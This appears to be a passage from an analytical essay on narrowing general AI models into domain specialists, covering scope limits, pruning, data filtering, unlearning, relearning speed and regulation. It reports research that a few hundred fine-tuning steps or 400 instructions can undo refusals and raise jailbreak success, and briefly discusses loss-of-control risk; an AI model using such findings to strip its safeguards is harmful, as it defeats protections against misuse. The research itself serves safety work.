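Whether a collection of separate skills counts as intelligence depends on the definition, but the evidence about people is more relevant to expert models. Studies show that the top level of skill in one field doesn't carry over to another. They leave open whether a doctor could reach that level, or use it with a patient, without abilities that doctors in both fields share. A neurologist who misreads a heart case, for example, can still read the patient's notes, follow an argument and work out that a man who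 lives alone has nobody to drive him home.

An archipelago would also need a way to combine its experts. A question about water tablets and a coach trip needs both medical and everyday knowledge. McCarthy's example of the horse at the birthday party has the same problem. If one part of the system decides which experts to consult and combines their answers, that part needs some breadth itself.

*Language and Thought* (2025) takes a more favourable view of language models, arguing that they reason across many fields with a lot of competence and common sense, despite systematic failures. It finds little evidence that other AI systems do so to the same degree, and the chess and protein programs described earlier are consistent with this. The paper limits the comparison to today's systems, because animals and infants reason about several kinds of things without words. But broad performance can't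 show whether a model has one general ability or many separate skills, since a large enough collection of skills would look the same from the outside.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the most direct case for narrow experts, arguing that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. It starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every possible problem. A system with limited resources should therefore do better if it spends them on fewer tasks. The paper adds that tasks can interfere with one another during training, and gives AlphaFold as an example of what concentrating on one task can achieve.

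The theorem is weaker support than it sounds. It covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern that any method could learn. Medicine and law are a tiny and closely related part of that space, with a common language and many of the same facts about how people behave. The theorem doesn't establish whether a model that learns both will be worse at either. AlphaFold's task is closed, and the experiments with languages suggest that sharing a model does reduce performance, but by less as models grow.

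The paper also points to models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and argues that even general models succeed by specialising internally. This fits the picture of many separate circuits, but the specialised parts need not match fields that people would recognise. If one part handles numbers and another handles negation, medical and legal models would each need both.

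Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that the claim that human intelligence is specialised confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* replies that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. It says even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. That may be right, but by this measure a system that could do everything an educated person can do would also be specialised, and it would be far too broad for anyone who wanted a narrow model for safety.

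The paper's goal is a system that can learn new tasks quickly. It says that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires the ability to learn generic knowledge, and it does not propose building each specialist from its own field's data alone. It suggests getting generic knowledge by training on large amounts of unlabelled data, the general approach behind today's language models, though it favours systems that predict how the world changes over ones that predict the next token.

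## What remains when a general model is narrowed

Suppose a company wants a medical chatbot that is good at medicine and bad at everything else. The chatbot still has to read ordinary English, know why a patient might skip her water tablets before a coach trip, and follow an argument. A model that can do this can probably do a lot of other work too. If expertise depends on general ability in this way, a narrowed chatbot can stay useful only if it keeps much of its general ability.

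How much this matters depends on which abilities the model has to keep. A chatbot with everyday knowledge and sound reasoning, but no knowledge of chemistry, programming or law, would be far narrower than today's general models, though still far broader than AlphaFold.

### Limits on use, specialist training and removal

Narrowing a model may mean limiting what it will answer, training it further in one field, or removing its other abilities. These methods offer very different guarantees about which abilities remain.

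The simplest way to narrow a general model is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer puts before every conversation. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared this with several stronger methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one test, on classification and text-generation tasks, a model with a system prompt refused only 42% of irrelevant requests of kinds not found in the training examples. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that unwanted requests scramble its internal processing, raised this to 79%. When the examples of irrelevant requests were varied enough, fine-tuning the model to refuse them worked best.

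These methods control what a product will usually answer without changing what the model can do. Yunis and colleagues say that such products need general language understanding, which the model keeps. A company that runs the model on its own computers can enforce the limit fairly well, because users never get the parameters. If the company publishes them, anyone with modest resources can try to train the refusals away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind.

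Specialist training guarantees even less about other fields. It can damage a model's performance there, but O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that survive underneath. Specialist training can also make a model more willing to use those abilities. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small general models on medical instructions, and all four then gave harmful answers more often. One set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, succeeded 18.1% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model before this training and 60.3% after.

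Removal is more ambitious because it is meant to leave the model unable to do other work, even for someone who has a copy of its parameters. Since a low score doesn't prove that an ability is gone, researchers also measure how much retraining it takes to restore the ability.

### Pruning a model down to one skill

Michaud and colleagues first tried removal in their parity networks. This time each network learned two composite tasks that had no bits in common, and the researchers wanted to keep one and destroy the other. They gave each neuron $g$ a score for how much the wanted task depended on it:

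$$s_g=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta)-L(\theta_g^{*})\right]\right|$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the loss on an example of the wanted task, $\theta_g^{*}$ is the parameters with the neuron and its connections deleted, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. The researchers deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first, then trained the network for another 1,000 steps. That is too few to learn the composite from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived.

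Even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without harming the wanted skill, they could often recover some of the unwanted one. The two skills were unrelated, but the network had spread both across the same neurons. The amount of overlap varied with the network's random starting values, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill cleanly.

A penalty called group lasso fixed the problem. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted task while also minimising the size of its neurons:

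$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta)\right]+\lambda\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^{2}}$$

The square root is the overall size of neuron $g$'s parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with two parameters, 3 and 4, adds 5 to the sum. The penalty pushes a small neuron toward zero as strongly as a large one, whereas a penalty on the squared parameters would weaken as they shrank. A neuron that does too little for the wanted task therefore shrinks to zero. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the network more heavily and could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

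So entanglement doesn't always prevent removal. But this was an easy case, because neither parity task used any part of the other. A doctor's work uses reading and everyday knowledge, and no penalty can remove an ability the model needs for that work without making it worse at the work.

Pruning also did well on a simple image task. The researchers took a network that recognised handwritten digits and tried to make a small one that recognised only the even digits, with a target of 97% accuracy. Distillation and training from scratch could not consistently reach that target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but heavy pruning could.

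They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta with about 1 billion parameters, into a smaller model for predicting Python files. Its predictions quickly got worse as they deleted neurons, but a little more training on Python recovered the lost performance. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly reduced its performance, and plain pruning followed by retraining seemed more efficient overall.

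At the same final size and with the same amount of Python data, this method substantially outperformed both training a new model from scratch and distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Michaud and colleagues call the result tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model. The comparison also counts only the new data, although the pruned model had already been through Llama's general pretraining and the other two started from random parameters. A developer who already has a general model can save effort by reusing its parameters, but the result doesn't show that the finished model could have done without general training.

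After some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones with the lowest scores. If Llama had kept its Python skill in one group of neurons and its knowledge of cooking in another, choosing carefully should have helped. The Python skill seems to be spread widely, at least as far as this scoring method could detect, and retraining accounted for most of the recovery in performance.

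Most importantly, Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned Llama models only on Python, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The experiment produced smaller Python models, but we don't know how narrow they were. They may have lost the general model's knowledge of Roman history and home cooking, or kept a good deal of it.

### Removing one field from a general model

Researchers have had more success with the opposite task, removing one field and keeping the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data that left out text related to biological threats. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, they discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in a later stage and kept the harmless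 ones.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on biothreat questions when they could not compare the possible answers. They showed no overall decline in other subjects, reading comprehension or common sense. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

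In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but was not noticeably worse at biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

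A model can therefore have general ability without medical knowledge. That doesn't show it could be good at medicine without general ability, because answering a patient takes reading, everyday knowledge and sometimes arithmetic, while reading doesn't require medical knowledge. Removing the medical text from a general collection discards a modest part of it, but keeping only the medical text would also discard most of the text the model learned to read from, and nearly all of the collection overall.

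Removing a field from a finished model is harder than leaving it out of training. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) pruned the neurons that general models used for computer code. In the largest model, pruning that raised perplexity on code 64-fold also doubled perplexity on general text. *Reveal and Release* (2025) had better results with coding and mathematics, two fields that seem to share neurons. Its method reduced the model's score on a strict coding test to zero while preserving the model's ability to solve school maths problems.

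Another approach is to decide during training where the model will store a field. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that works as follows:

1. The developer reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted field.
2. When the model trains on text from that field, only the reserved parameters change.
3. When it trains on other text, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
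4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried something similar with a model that had already finished pretraining. The model was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks called experts. The researchers tried to move the unwanted knowledge into experts that they could then delete, but knowledge is hard to gather once it has spread through a model's parameters. With the masking rule alone, the remaining parameters scored 68.4% on the paper's measure of the unwanted knowledge, and the full method lowered this only to 64.3%.

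### How quickly a missing field comes back

A model that keeps its general ability has a head start in relearning whatever it lost. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this by taking a skill's tokens out of the training loss but leaving them in the text that the model reads. For some skills, the effect followed a simple rule. If the model trains on a fraction $f$ of the skill's tokens, its odds of success at a given point are

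$$\text{odds}(f)=f\,\text{odds}(1)+(1-f)\,\text{odds}(0),$$

where $\text{odds}(1)$ belongs to a model that trained on all of those tokens and $\text{odds}(0)$ to a model that trained on none, provided that both predict other text equally well. Suppose the first succeeds 90% of the time, which is odds of 9, and the second 50%, which is odds of 1. A model that trained on a tenth of the tokens would then have odds of 1.8, or a success rate of about 64%. Most of that comes from the rest of the training data.

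The rule worked without adjustment for chess models responding to check and for a 7-billion-parameter language model naming countries' capitals. Other skills needed extra fitting. But models generally learned something about a skill without training on it. Chess models trained only on games without checks were tested on the first check in new games. Their top-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for ordinary models. They also gave a lot of probability to illegal moves, so they had learned which replies were good better than they had learned that a player must get out of check.

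When the researchers restored the missing tokens, the models caught up quickly. The most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the tokens a new model would have needed, or 3.1–7.5% counting a warm-up stage. To check that the models weren't just fast at learning anything, the researchers also taught them a scrambled version of the rule, which was just as hard for a new model to learn. The scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the true one, so much of the head start was specific to chess.

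The results were similar for a programming language. A 7-billion-parameter model whose training data excluded 97% of documents about Rust predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the Rust data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. At first, 18% of the Rust functions it wrote compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13% of its original training, the figures were 37% and 41%.

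O'Brien and colleagues found that their models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens, but Marosi and Antal point out that this is only 0.055% of the original training. A longer attempt might have succeeded. Filtering a skill out of the training data still protects better than removing the skill later. In chess, models that had never trained on a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned and then lost it.

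A narrow medical model could have the same weakness. If it kept enough language and reasoning to be a good doctor, those abilities would probably help it learn law or programming from less data than a new model would need. In chess and web text, Marosi and Antal found that the resources needed to acquire a missing skill fell as models improved in general, by about a factor of ten for each step on their scale. They did not test models stripped of nearly everything outside one field, so the claim about medical models is only an inference.

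### Keeping one field and removing the rest

Sasaki and colleagues come closest to testing the reverse case directly. Their method, exclusive unlearning, specifies only what a model should keep. The training minimises

$$L=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]-(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{medical}}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

The first term lowers the probability of text $x$ that the model itself generates. This pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability, which would leave it with no knowledge. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on medical instructions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

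The table gives percentage scores before and after this training for two of the four models tested. The second column shows the score expected from guessing.

| Test | Guessing | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (average of four tests) | varies | 42.9 → 44.7 | 50.6 → 47.5 |
| Easy school science | 25 | 70.5 → 57.4 | 76.3 → 47.9 |
| Physical common sense | 50 | 75.8 → 60.7 | 77.3 → 64.2 |
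| Everyday situations | 25 | 50.7 → 29.5 | 59.6 → 35.4 |
| Many academic subjects | 25 | 39.3 → 29.8 | 44.2 → 23.1 |
| School maths problems | 0 | 18.5 → 0.0 | 71.3 → 0.4 |

These results count against the strongest version of the worry. OLMo lost almost all of its school maths ability and did no better than guessing on academic subjects, but its medical score dropped by only 3 points. Ordinary medical fine-tuning lowered that score by nearly as much, to 48.0%. GPT-5 also rated OLMo's answers to 1,000 real patients' questions, and the average fell from 3.83 to 3.79 out of 5.

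However, the medical ability that survived was modest to begin with. A model that answers about half of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly is far less capable than a doctor, and a more capable model might rely more on what this training removes. Which abilities seem unnecessary also depends on the tests. OLMo apparently didn't need school maths for these medical questions, but a doctor needs it to work out a child's dose from her weight.

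The method also did not separate medicine cleanly from other subjects. Sasaki and colleagues found that many of the general requests the models still answered were about health, care or biology. Real patients' messages also mix medicine with everyday life, so fine-tuning on medical instructions may preserve some of the common sense needed to answer them. The models' scores for physical common sense fell but stayed well above chance.

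The unwanted abilities also remained. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on just 400 ordinary instructions, about 40% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities rather than fully erasing them, and recommend it only where nobody will train the model further. They also trained a model from random parameters on the medical instructions, and it scored nearly 0% because it had not learned to write. There were only about 52,000 of these instructions, far too few to teach a language, so the experiment doesn't test what a large medical collection could do.

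A developer might get better results by building a model that comes apart easily. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts, 8 of which work on each token. In an ordinary model of this kind, every token can use any expert. In EMO, all the tokens in a document have to choose from the same pool. If $p_t$ gives the model's preference for each expert at token $t$, the pool for a document of $T$ tokens is

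$$\mathcal{D}=\text{the } d \text{ experts with the highest values of } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t.$$

A document is usually about one subject, so the experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or US politics, although nobody had labelled the documents. In the ordinary model, experts specialised in things like prepositions and proper names.

This made it possible to keep only the experts for one field. With 32 of the 128 experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point in the chosen field, while the ordinary model lost more than 10. With 16 experts, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15. EMO's 32-expert subsets also did at least as well as a model of that size trained from scratch. With all 128 experts, EMO performed about as well as the ordinary model, so developers would not have to give up much performance to make a model separable.

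But the main experiments tested each subset only in its own field. Every subset also kept the attention heads and one expert that all tokens share, and these may hold a lot of general ability, so a health subset might still be able to discuss politics. Other studies test both general and specialist ability. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) deleted 25% of a model and reported both scores. *Dissecting Language Models* pruned models to keep code ability while damaging general text ability, and also did the reverse, but it measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do a programmer's job.

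None of these experiments produced a model that does a professional's work in an open-ended field, does badly outside it, and stays that way after substantial retraining. Exclusive unlearning came closest, but its models were weak at medicine and easily regained the harmful abilities. We therefore can't say whether a model could lose most of its general ability and still do expert work in medicine or law.

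### What proposals for narrow AI assume

Michaud and colleagues cite K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, in support of an ecosystem of narrow AI tools. They argue that people would be less likely to lose control of such tools. For this argument to hold, each tool must lack enough of the skills a system needs to act on its own, though it needn't be as narrow as AlphaFold. A medical tool that reads messages, plans treatment and checks for exceptions already has several of those skills.

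Someone or something also has to pass work between the tools. If doctors and lawyers do this, they keep control much as MYCIN's users did, but it takes up their time. If a general model does it, the ecosystem still includes a general model.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the US bill described earlier, would exempt narrow systems from its permanent ban. A powerful general model that a developer had narrowed would be exempt only if its breadth was hard to restore. Retraining on 400 examples is clearly easy. Retraining on 13% as much data as the original training used is probably too expensive for a hobbyist, but not for a large company. Regulators would need to say how much data and computing power retraining can require and still count as easy. They would also need to test whether broad ability returns, since experiments so far have mostly restored one skill or field at a time.

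The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models count as general and so fall under the parts of the EU's AI Act that began to apply on 2 August 2025. They don't address how to make narrow models. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the test is whether a model took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines had suggested a threshold of $10^{22}$ operations, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes as a proxy for generality and capability.

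The law firm Freshfields explains that the threshold is only indicative. A model above it doesn't count as general-purpose if it can do only narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images, and one below it may count if it is general enough. The Commission also treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign that a model is general.

Computing power is a crude measure of breadth. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For BloombergGPT, with 50 billion parameters and 569 billion training tokens, that gives

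$$6\times(5\times10^{10})\times(5.69\times10^{11})\approx1.7\times10^{23},$$

which is above the threshold. NYU Langone's largest hospital model, Lang1, comes to about $3\times10^{22}$ if it saw each of its 707 billion tokens once, which is below. Yet Lang1's training data contained a much larger share of general text. The threshold measures how much training a model had, not how varied it was, so the exceptions matter.

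Treating language as a sign of generality is more reasonable, since nearly all the specialist language models described so far learned from broad text. The two examples of exempt models also perform closed or nearly closed tasks. A chatbot narrowed to medicine would be harder to classify, because answering patients, summarising records and explaining a diagnosis could count as several distinct tasks or as one narrow field. The guidelines determine which obligations a provider has and do not ban general models, so misclassifying a model would do less harm than it would under a law that banned them.

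### How partial narrowing can reduce risk

Even partly narrowing a model can make it safer. O'Brien and colleagues kept their models' general ability intact while removing a kind of knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Exclusive unlearning cut the success rate of two sets of jailbreaks against OLMo from over 26% to 0.3% or less. A determined person with the parameters could probably undo these changes, but a company that keeps the parameters private would still prevent a lot of misuse. Even when the parameters are public, having to find data and pay for retraining will deter some people.

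Regulators could also list the abilities a legal model must not have, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, instead of requiring it to be bad at everything except law. Developers already have some evidence that they can meet such a requirement without damaging the rest of the model, and testers would know what to look for.

General ability limits how much protection filtering gives. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on biothreat questions. The models lacked the facts but could still use them when they were supplied, so anyone who found the right document could restore much of the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the tested defences held against retraining combined with a supplied passage.

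Partial narrowing is also better suited to limiting the misuse of dangerous knowledge than to keeping a system under human control. Removing virology from a legal model makes it less useful to a terrorist, because making a biological weapon takes particular facts and techniques, which developers can try to leave out. It does little to stop the model from acting on its own, because a system that escaped human control would rely more on planning, reasoning and an understanding of how people behave, which a good doctor or lawyer also needs.
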